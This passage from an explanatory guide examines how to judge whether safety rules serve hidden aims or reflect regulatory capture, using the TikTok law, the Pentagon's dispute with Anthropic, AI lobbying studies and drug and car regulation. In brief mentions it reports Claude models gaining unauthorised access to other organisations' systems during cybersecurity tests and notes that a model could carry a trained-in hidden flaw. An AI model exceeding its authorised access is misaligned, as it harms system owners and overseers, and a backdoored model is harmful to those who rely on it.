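The third case deals with mixed motives. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle*, an Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress. Telling the station was protected speech, but he had also made obscene gestures at students. The Court did not want his speech to leave him better off than a teacher who had misbehaved without contacting the station, so it set out a two-step test. The teacher must first show that his speech was a substantial factor in the decision. The board can then defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway.

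### The checklist

Six checks bring these methods together, and each has an innocent explanation that an assessor should try to rule out.

| Check | What to ask | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fit** | Does the provision catch the dangerous cases and leave the harmless ones alone? | Lawmakers may have started with the largest danger |
| **Less restrictive alternatives** | Would a milder rule prevent as much harm, and did officials consider one? | The milder rule may be too hard to enforce |
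| **Exemptions** | Does each exemption have a reason connected to the hazard? | Another legal duty may require it |
| **Timing** | What happened just before the decision, and had the hazard changed? | An accident may have drawn attention to an old danger |
| **Departures from normal procedure** | Which steps did officials skip, and did they write down their reasons before or after deciding? | There may have been an emergency |
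| **Selective enforcement** | Do others who pose the same danger get the same treatment? | A small agency may start with the biggest offender |

After these checks, the *Mt. Healthy* question is whether officials would have adopted the same provision without the second aim. A useful way to answer it is to write down the rule that a government concerned only with the hazard would probably have made. Any difference between that rule and the real one needs an explanation.

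A clue is strong evidence of a hidden aim if it is much more likely under that aim than under the stated one. Suppose an assessor thinks a provision is equally likely to be honest or protectionist, then finds an exemption that is three times as likely in a protectionist rule as in an honest one. The odds of protectionism become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second clue of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 1, but only if it is independent of the first. A skipped consultation and a thin written record may both result from the same rush, in which case they are closer to one clue than two.

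### The TikTok law

In April 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. It required app stores and hosting companies to stop serving the app in the United States on 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The government warned that China could obtain data about 170 million American users and secretly influence what they watched.

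TikTok argued that the law was really about speech. It said the government could restrict data practices directly, and that the worry about manipulation was a worry about what Americans might see. Some evidence supports this. Congress named TikTok in the law but not Chinese shopping apps, which also collect a lot of data, and it exempted apps whose main purpose is posting reviews. TikTok had offered a security agreement under which an American company would store the data. Shortly after the law passed, Senator Mitt Romney linked the strong support for it to the number of TikTok posts mentioning Palestinians.

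The government's case was also strong. Officials had worried about TikTok since at least 2019, before the war in Gaza. They had negotiated over the security agreement for years and concluded that they could not check whether ByteDance was complying. Congress had also passed a companion law that stops data brokers from selling sensitive American data to China, which closed one obvious gap.

Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), finding that it did not violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The justices assumed that the manipulation argument might be an improper reason and asked, much as in *Mt. Healthy*, whether Congress would have passed the law without it. They concluded that the concern about data was enough. They also accepted that Congress could deal with one app first and deferred to the government's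 judgment that the security agreement would not work.

Then nobody enforced the law. The outgoing Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to its successor. Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025), a hostile account of the ruling, contrasted this with the urgency the government had claimed. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in his first term and had since come to like it, took office the day after the law took effect. He ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, then renewed the pause four times. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was well advanced.

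In December 2025 TikTok signed a deal to create an American joint venture whose investors include the American software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, as NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reports. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, and users stayed on the same app, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). By July 2026 government lawyers had decided that officials could use TikTok on government devices again.

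The 19.9% stake is just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. Such drafting is ordinary, but it shows the parties designed the deal to meet the legal definition. Whether the deal also removes the two hazards depends on who can see the data and who controls the recommendation algorithm, which came from ByteDance. The law forbids cooperating with ByteDance on running the algorithm, and the joint venture says it will retrain it on American data.

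The delays are weak evidence about what Congress wanted in 2024, because a different branch of government chose them. They are better evidence about the president, who seems to have wanted a deal with American investors more than a quick end to Chinese access. Even if the law was meant to force a sale, and the threat of enforcement did lead to one, the government left in place for a year a danger it had described to the Supreme Court as grave. Either officials thought the danger was less urgent than they had said, or they were willing to accept it while they negotiated.

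Congress probably passed the law mainly for security. Its enforcement also served commercial and political aims, which the Supreme Court could not have considered in January 2025.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The second case is harder because two courts have disagreed about it. American defence agencies have used the Claude models, made by the American AI company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's contracts with them barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

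Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new term. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the service. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on the 26th.

The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, in a post that called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 2 and 3 March.

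#### The case that it was retaliation

On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) uses nearly every item on the checklist:

- **Fit.** The law that the department used in this case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The department first said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but it could not show that the company had any access to Claude once it was running on military systems. By the end, the government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.
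- **Less restrictive alternatives.** Officials had to explain to Congress which milder measures they had considered. Their letters asserted that none was available and gave no discussion. In an earlier ruling, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes, Lin wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude".
- **Timing.** For two years the department had accepted Anthropic's restrictions, granted it a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The only risk analysis, four pages long, came one business day *after* Hegseth had announced the result.
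- **Departures from normal procedure.** The rules call for a risk assessment by the department's intelligence under secretary. The official who wrote it, Emil Michael, was the research under secretary, and he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic.
- **Selective enforcement.** The only thing that set Anthropic apart from other suppliers, on the government's account, was a lack of "trust", which its memo tied partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

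The government's other conduct was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Later that spring, officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

Lin then turned to the *Mt. Healthy* question. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term and kept quiet. Lin said the government had to show that it *would* have acted anyway, not just that it *could* have, and found that it had not done so. She contrasted this case, in which the hostile language was in the orders themselves, with *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, in which a few hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points had not been enough to prove retaliation.

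#### The case that it was about the contract

A month later a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a challenge to a parallel designation under a different law. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a more ordinary risk, that Claude would not work when needed. A commander could reasonably worry about this because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and its restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way.

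On this view, the department was not punishing Anthropic for speech. Anthropic had advocated AI regulation for years without losing its contracts, and lost them when it refused a term the department considered essential. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) makes the related point that refusing a contract term on principle is not itself speech, though it adds caveats.

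Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the courts had to decide.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose conduct the law covers** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What the court reviewed** | The ban across all agencies, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
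| **The risk it considered** | Secret tampering | Built-in limits that might block a military task |
| **Why it thought the department acted** | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The courts also saw the same incidents differently. Lin noted that the refusals at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had come from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation.

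#### Weighing the two

Neither court's explanation covers everything the government did, which is a reason to judge the measures separately. Hegseth's threat of 24 February depended on whether Anthropic accepted the term, so the department would probably have excluded even a company that refused quietly, at least from its own systems. The timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism of the term, because both came on the same day.

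The broader measures are much harder to explain this way. They look like punishment, as does the language that came with them. A fear that Claude might fail in combat is no reason for a housing finance regulator to drop it, or for a military supplier to stop using it on unrelated work. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' dealings.

A third possibility is that the department used the designation as leverage. That would explain why Hegseth threatened in a single meeting to treat Anthropic both as a danger and as essential, and why Michael was still negotiating after the designation. Leverage need not be retaliation for speech, but it is also not protection against sabotage, the hazard named in both laws.

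The legal position is unsettled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the Washington case as ongoing in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary to define key terms, although Congress's own words point to other kinds of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court changes the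 result, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Where the method can mislead

Legislators can vote for the same law for different reasons. The Supreme Court warned in 1968, in a case about burning draft cards, that one legislator's reasons for speaking about a law may differ from many others' reasons for voting for it. Romney's remark about TikTok shows what one senator believed about his colleagues. Others voted for the law because of privacy, rivalry with China, or the aid to Ukraine and Israel in the same package. A law's design is usually better evidence of its purpose than speeches are, because everyone who voted for the law approved the same text. If one official made the decision, as with the Pentagon's designation, that official's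 words are much stronger evidence.

Officials can also write a record that misrepresents how they made a decision. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the US census. The commerce secretary had said that the Justice Department needed the answers to protect minority voters, but documents showed that he had wanted the question first and then looked for a department to request it. The Court called his stated reason contrived. The Pentagon's statement that no milder measure was available is a smaller example, since nothing in its files showed that anyone had looked for one.

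Those officials left evidence behind. More careful ones will consult the right people, write a long risk assessment and avoid insults, so a clean record is weaker evidence of an honest purpose than a bad record is of a hidden one. The first version of Trump's 2017 ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries was rushed out, and courts quickly blocked it. The third version followed a worldwide review of other countries' vetting and included two countries without Muslim majorities. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2018, by 5 to 4, despite Trump's earlier calls for a ban on Muslims entering the country. The review may have improved the policy or only the paperwork.

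Courts also examine national security decisions less closely than others. In April 2026, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case went on, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. This caution is reasonable because judges know less than generals about military needs, and mistakes can kill people. But it lets a government win without proving that its stated reason was the real one.

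An assessor does not have to defer in the same way, and can say that a lawful measure probably had another aim. But officials may have secret evidence that would explain a suspicious-looking measure. In the TikTok case, the government gave the Supreme Court classified material, and the justices decided the case without using it. If officials have published little evidence for a security rule, an assessor should ask whether they could have released more without helping an enemy. A general description of how an attack would work is usually safe to publish, but the Pentagon did not explain in its four pages how Anthropic could have carried one out.

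## Testing a charge of regulatory capture

Evidence that a provision serves a second aim doesn't show who introduced that aim. People often blame regulatory capture, and often with little evidence. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, called the idea "much-abused" and asked for more rigour in its use.

### Carpenter's standard of proof

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, of Harvard Business School, have set out a demanding standard. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, speak of capture only if the industry acted on purpose to get the result. Someone who alleges it should do three things:

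1. State a model of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove it wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted deliberately to get the shift, and that its action plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Nobody has a neutral measure of the public interest. Some people measure it by what voters and their representatives repeatedly choose, and others by economists' estimates of costs and benefits. Carpenter, in an article for ProMarket, suggests using the laws that Congress has passed. Capture then means that an agency favours the industry against the intent of the law. This test works for an established agency, but not if the charge is that companies shaped the law itself, as it often is with AI. For a new AI bill, an assessor has to say which harms the bill should prevent and what cost would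 be reasonable.

The cause is usually the hardest part of the charge to prove. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways. Olney predicted that the commission would come to see things as the railways did and protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

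In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasters, and scholars came to treat the decision as a classic example of incumbents keeping out rivals. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that historians who examined the record more closely found essentially no evidence of capture. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

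Every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find them, as the economist Roger Noll observed. Regulators may also lean towards an industry for honest reasons. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that officials who oversee a complicated business need information that only the business has, and that relying on that information may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. This probably applies to AI, because developers know much more about their models than any official does.

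Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that Stigler used as an example, the closest thing to a proven American case of capture. Even there, they think the proof that the airlines caused the policy is incomplete.

One objection is that hardly any real case could pass such a test, since companies do much of their lobbying in private. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some capture, but they think false alarms are far more common. An assessor who needs to judge a rule now can use a middle category, "plausible but unproven", for cases where a company clearly pushed for a change but nobody can show that the push influenced the rule.

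### Strong and weak capture

Proving capture isn't enough to show that a rule should be repealed. Capture is *weak* if industry influence has made a rule worse but the public is still better off with it than without it. It is *strong* if the public would be better off without the rule, or with a completely new one.

Moss and Carpenter start with the benefits the rule would have without industry influence, then subtract its ordinary costs and the harm the influence has done to the public. Capture is weak if the result is above a minimum that the assessor sets, which can be zero. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

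| Rule | Benefits | Ordinary costs | Loss from influence | Net benefit | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful rule, some influence | 100 | 60 | 25 | 15 | Weak |
| Useful rule, heavy influence | 100 | 60 | 50 | −10 | Strong |
| Marginal rule, slight influence | 100 | 95 | 10 | −5 | Strong |

A little influence is enough to ruin a rule that was barely worth having. But the public could still gain from a rule that an industry wrote entirely.

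Carpenter defines strong capture differently in the ProMarket article, where it means that the industry effectively writes and carries out the policy, whatever the net effect on the public. The net-benefit definition is more useful for judging a safety rule because it helps decide what to do next. If capture is weak, the sensible response is usually to repair the rule or the agency. Moss and Carpenter's suggestions include independent experts, consumer representatives and an official "devil's advocate" inside the agency.

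### Strict rules that block rivals, and weak rules

Stigler worried about capture in which rules keep competitors out, which Carpenter and Moss call *entry-barrier* capture. They contrast it with *corrosive* capture, in which companies get regulators to weaken rules, stop enforcing them or not write them at all.

Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably the more common of the two. Many modern rules on health, safety and the environment apply across industries, and companies can easily agree that they want lower costs. They find it harder to agree on a barrier that helps some of them and hurts others. In one plausible example from banking, two federal agencies declared in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised.

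The word "weak" can be misleading. Suppose a strict rule would have prevented 100 deaths a year, and lobbying reduces it to one that prevents five at almost no cost. This is weak capture, because the rule is still better than none, but 95 more people die each year than would have under the strict rule. An assessor should therefore report the size of the loss as well as the label.

A weak rule can also be worse than no rule. If a weak federal law overrides stronger state laws, it should be compared with those laws, because people may lose protection they already had. A rule can also put the duty on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. It finds that a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make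 the final product less safe than no regulation would, while an appropriate standard for both companies can improve safety and performance. This mathematical result about simplified companies shows that the danger is possible, but not how often it occurs. The danger matters because developers have an obvious reason to prefer rules that fall on their customers.

If strong capture has made a rule too weak, repealing it would be an odd remedy. Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the whole arrangement with one that imposes the necessary limits.

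### What studies of AI policy have found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. Most interviewees worked in the United States, in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation of general-purpose AI, or none. Only three brought up the use of regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet succeeded commercially, so they had little to protect. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

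The first of these reasons is weaker now that AI companies have a great deal of business to protect. The second is better, but it only covers competition among the leading companies. A small company that adapts someone else's model doesn't need a billion dollars, but paperwork could still keep it out of the market.

Most of the interviewees described capture of American AI policy as a risk and did not think it had already happened. The channel they named most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Wei and colleagues did not interview anyone who worked at a company developing general-purpose models. They found little agreement about what regulation should achieve. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but interviewees named 14 different goals in all, including innovation and community empowerment. So people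 who disagree about capture in AI may be disagreeing about what the public interest is.

Two theoretical papers from 2025 describe opposite dangers. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Metcalf argues in the journal *AI & Society* that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to exploitation by powerful incumbents for economic or political advantage. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use technical claims about safety to steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit them. A company could do both by asking for strict rules for others and voluntary standards for itself. Neither argument establishes how often companies do either.

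In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of alleged capture in AI. They listed 27 "mechanisms", such as lobbying, hiring former officials and hyping technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency.

Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their number is not a count of captured policies. Under Carpenter's standard, most of their mechanisms would be evidence of industry action, but the shift in policy and the causal link would still need to be proved. Some are even weaker evidence of capture. One of the largest categories covers companies that break or stretch existing laws on copyright, privacy and competition, which may be serious wrongdoing but doesn't necessarily mean that the companies influenced those laws.

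The choice of articles also strongly affected the results. Experts had collected 25 of them because they concerned capture, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits.

| | 25 articles from the experts' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
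| Articles that mention the "revolving door" between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

The articles were difficult to code. Two people read each one, and before discussion they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is normal, but another team could easily have reached a different total. The study is more useful as a list of things to look for and a record of the arguments companies use than for its total. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which fits the fear of weak rules that Wei and colleagues heard.

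Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one way that capture could work. When a US agency plans a rule, it usually has to invite and consider public comments. Companies might win by submitting more technical information than anyone else can match. The researchers analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and counted the sources each comment cited.

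Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but this was not unusual. Across all groups, 38 organisations accounted for 55% of self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

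This is decent evidence that companies don't overwhelm regulators with citations in public comments, but not that they lack influence. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments changed any rules, and companies have better ways to influence rules. Even when an agency cites a comment, the comment may not have changed the rule. Alexander Love, as described by Tran and colleagues, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies sometimes cite comments mainly to protect a rule from lawsuits.

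### Lobbying and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues quote from the advocacy group Public Citizen. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

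Companies have since begun to spend heavily on elections. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. Super PACs are American political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Birhane and colleagues report early pledges of tens of millions of dollars, and by the end of 2025 the group's backers had committed about $125 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

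These sums show that both camps are trying to influence policy, and that at that stage the opponents of strict rules had much more to spend. They can't show who succeeded, because a candidate may win for reasons unrelated to AI, and donors often support politicians who already agree with them. Still, if industry money counts against a rule that Anthropic supports, it must also count against having no rules, which is what Andreessen Horowitz supports.

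### OpenAI's proposal on Chinese models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to OpenAI's best public models at reasoning. In March, OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas on a national AI Action Plan. It described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled. It warned that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data, that the Communist Party could make it tamper with its models, and that the models were more likely to help with crimes such as identity fraud. OpenAI proposed a ban, in countries friendly to the United States, on Chinese-made equipment such as Huawei's AI chips and on Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks.

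A safety rule that would remove cheap models from the market can easily look like an incumbent's attempt to outlaw a cheaper rival. To test that charge, we first need a model of the public interest. A reasonable one would weigh the protection of personal data and sensitive systems against the loss of cheap models and the competition they bring.

On that model, part of the proposal makes sense. DeepSeek's own app sends what people type to servers in China, so the worry about data is real there. But anyone can download R1 and run it on their own computers without sending anything to DeepSeek. Tampering is harder to rule out, because a developer could in principle train a hidden flaw into a model. That is a good reason to keep the model out of power stations, but a much weaker reason to keep it out of every office. A model that readily helps with fraud is dangerous wherever it comes from, so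 a rule about this should cover American models as well.

OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the ban would cover all Chinese models or only those that fail on privacy and security. The narrow version would fit the hazard fairly well, but the broad one would probably move policy away from the public interest.

However, the proposal had not produced such a move. Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from government devices in January and February 2025, before OpenAI wrote to the White House. The Action Plan, published that July, directed the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Party talking points, but it did not include the ban OpenAI had proposed.

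OpenAI's action is easy to prove, since it put its name to the document. Its intent is also fairly clear, because it argued openly that American AI should prevail over China's. But the charge of capture fails because policy did not shift. OpenAI had made a self-interested request about a hazard that was partly real.

If a government later adopts such a ban, the charge would be worth reassessing. It would be stronger if the ban's text used OpenAI's language and covered models that run entirely on American servers, and weaker if security officials had asked for the same ban based on their own evidence.

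In the same submission, OpenAI asked for federal relief from state AI laws. It was therefore seeking a strict rule against foreign rivals and lighter regulation of itself. The government later moved in the direction OpenAI wanted on state laws, and Birhane and colleagues point to an executive order against state AI regulation that President Trump signed in 2025. The charge of capture is therefore stronger on state laws, but still unproven. The accuser would have to show that the state laws were worth keeping, and that OpenAI and its allies influenced a president who had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety before OpenAI sent its submission.

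### Accusers have interests too

Companies can profit from accusing others of capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations that serve the accuser, including those by Andreessen Horowitz and its co-founder Marc Andreessen. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would have to pay to comply with strict rules. That interest doesn't make its accusations false, any more than DuPont's profits made the ozone treaty a bad idea. But it is a reason to ask for evidence and to check whether the accuser objects as strongly when companies lobby *against* a rule. The charge that licensing AI developers would protect the largest ones deserves the same scrutiny.

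Think tanks and academics aren't neutral either. The R Street essay that casts AI developers as bootleggers cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high. R Street presents safety advocates as stoking these fears, but the poll also supports the simpler explanation that politicians adopt AI rules in response to voters. Carpenter warns that universities increasingly depend on money from governments and companies, which can affect how academics judge policy.

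The same kinds of evidence can confirm or refute a charge, whoever makes it.

| What to check | Supports the charge | Weakens the charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Who wanted the policy** | Mainly the companies that gain from it, against objections from people it was meant to protect | Consumers and other industries wanted it too, as with radio in 1927 |
| **When policy changed** | Soon after documented lobbying, with no new evidence about the danger | Before the company asked |
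| **What changed in the text** | A company's request appears in a later draft and makes the rule less protective | Officials acknowledged the request and left the rule alone |
| **What else officials relied on** | Little except the company's own claims | Independent evidence about the hazard |
| **What other governments did** | Places with less lobbying chose a more protective rule | Places without the industry chose much the same rule |

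Drafts, emails and records of meetings are the most useful evidence here, but outsiders often can't get them. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, should investigate capture. Carpenter thinks this is a good start because these officials have the power to trace an industry's influence, but worries that they are already too busy.

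## Estimating the harm a rule prevents

Whether or not an industry shaped a rule, an assessor has to estimate how much good it does. That means comparing the rule's results with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline for estimating the harm a rule prevents usually includes the laws already in force, the precautions companies were already taking, and any trend that was making the danger smaller or larger.

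A 1938 law kept the sedative thalidomide out of American pharmacies, though people often credit the US drug amendments of 1962. Congress passed the amendments after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. Very few were American because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug under the 1938 law, which already required evidence of safety. An assessment of the amendments should count only what they added, which was mainly a requirement to prove that a medicine works.

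A raw count of incidents before and after a rule is a poor substitute for a baseline. From 1968, the first federal safety standards for new American cars required features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Government figures for road deaths in the years that followed are confusing.

| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 32,697 | 8.8 |
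| 1960 | 36,399 | 5.1 |
| 1965 | 47,089 | 5.3 |
| 1972 | 54,589 | 4.3 |

The estimate of how many lives the standards saved depends on the baseline. US traffic deaths rose by 16% between 1965 and 1972, but Americans were driving much more, and deaths per mile fell by 18%. That rate had been falling since the 1940s, with a pause in the early 1960s. If it had kept falling at its average pace from 1947 to 1965, there would have been about 54,800 deaths in 1972, almost exactly the real number, which suggests the standards did nothing. If it had stayed at its 1965 level, there would have been about 66,800 deaths, which suggests the standards saved 12,000 lives that year.

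Governments also tend to act after an unusually bad year, and an ordinary year would probably have followed anyway.

The number of known incidents also depends on how carefully people look for them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A law that made every developer search this carefully would probably raise the number of known incidents even if it made AI safer.

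### Comparing with people the rule doesn't cover

A better baseline often comes from people or products outside the rule. *Difference-in-differences* uses them in three steps:

1. Measure the change in the covered group from before the rule to after it.
2. Measure the change in a similar uncovered group over the same period.
3. Subtract the second change from the first.

Suppose injuries per million users fall from 50 to 30 for a product the rule covers and from 40 to 32 for one it doesn't. The drops are 20 and 8, so the rule prevented an estimated 12 injuries per million users. This assumes that injuries would have changed by the same amount for both products without the rule.

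An *event study* helps check that assumption. The assessor calculates the gap between the groups for every year before and after the rule. If the gap was steady until the rule took effect and then began to change, the rule is a likely cause. If the gap was already changing before the rule, something else was affecting it.

Financial economists use the term "event study" for a different method. They predict a company's share price from movements in the whole market, and attribute any unusual movement on the day of an announcement to the news. This measures the profit investors expect from a rule, so it can help test whether the rule has a commercial aim, but it can't measure safety.

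A rule can also move a danger to products it doesn't cover. In February 2020 the FDA began to act against flavoured e-cigarettes with replaceable cartridges, but not disposable ones. In the government's youth survey, the share of high-school vapers using disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. Some of that shift came before the rule, because the market leader, Juul, had already withdrawn most of its flavours. Fewer students vaped overall, so the switch to disposables did not cancel the whole gain. An assessor should therefore measure the total harm across all the products people might switch to. China's limits on children's gaming need the same check, since children may borrow an adult's account or watch videos instead.

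### The 1962 drug amendments

The best-known attempt to weigh the 1962 drug amendments is economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the amendments. He found little sign that drugs from before 1962 had been worse than later ones, and concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

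Critics questioned his baseline because the number of new drugs had been falling since about 1960. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas addressed this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the amendments was therefore hurting drug research in both countries, but the larger American decline suggests that the amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Britain was not a completely unregulated comparison, because it set up its own drug safety reviews in 1964.

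Others replied by counting the harm that the amendments prevented. The FDA applied the new standard to medicines it had approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had found 2,225 of these products effective and 1,051 ineffective, so almost a third of those it had judged did not do what their makers claimed.

Peltzman's test relied partly on doctors abandoning bad drugs after trying them, which doctors did not always do. Many American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage, and continued after a large trial in 1953 found that it didn't work. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. The FDA did not warn against this use until that year, so the amendments did not protect these women quickly either.

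Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but probably wrong that it gave patients almost nothing in return, since it removed a thousand useless products from pharmacies. Nobody has a convincing count of the lives lost to drugs that never appeared, so the net effect on health remains uncertain. The effect on competition is clearer. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that the research productivity of small American drug companies collapsed, while the largest gained sales because they faced fewer rivals.

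### Car safety standards

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman argued that the car standards had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that the standards should have cut deaths by about 20%, but Peltzman compared actual deaths with a projection of the 1947 to 1965 pattern and found no such reduction. He suggested that this was because drivers who feel safer take more risks. Fewer people inside cars would die in each crash, but there would be more crashes and more pedestrian deaths.

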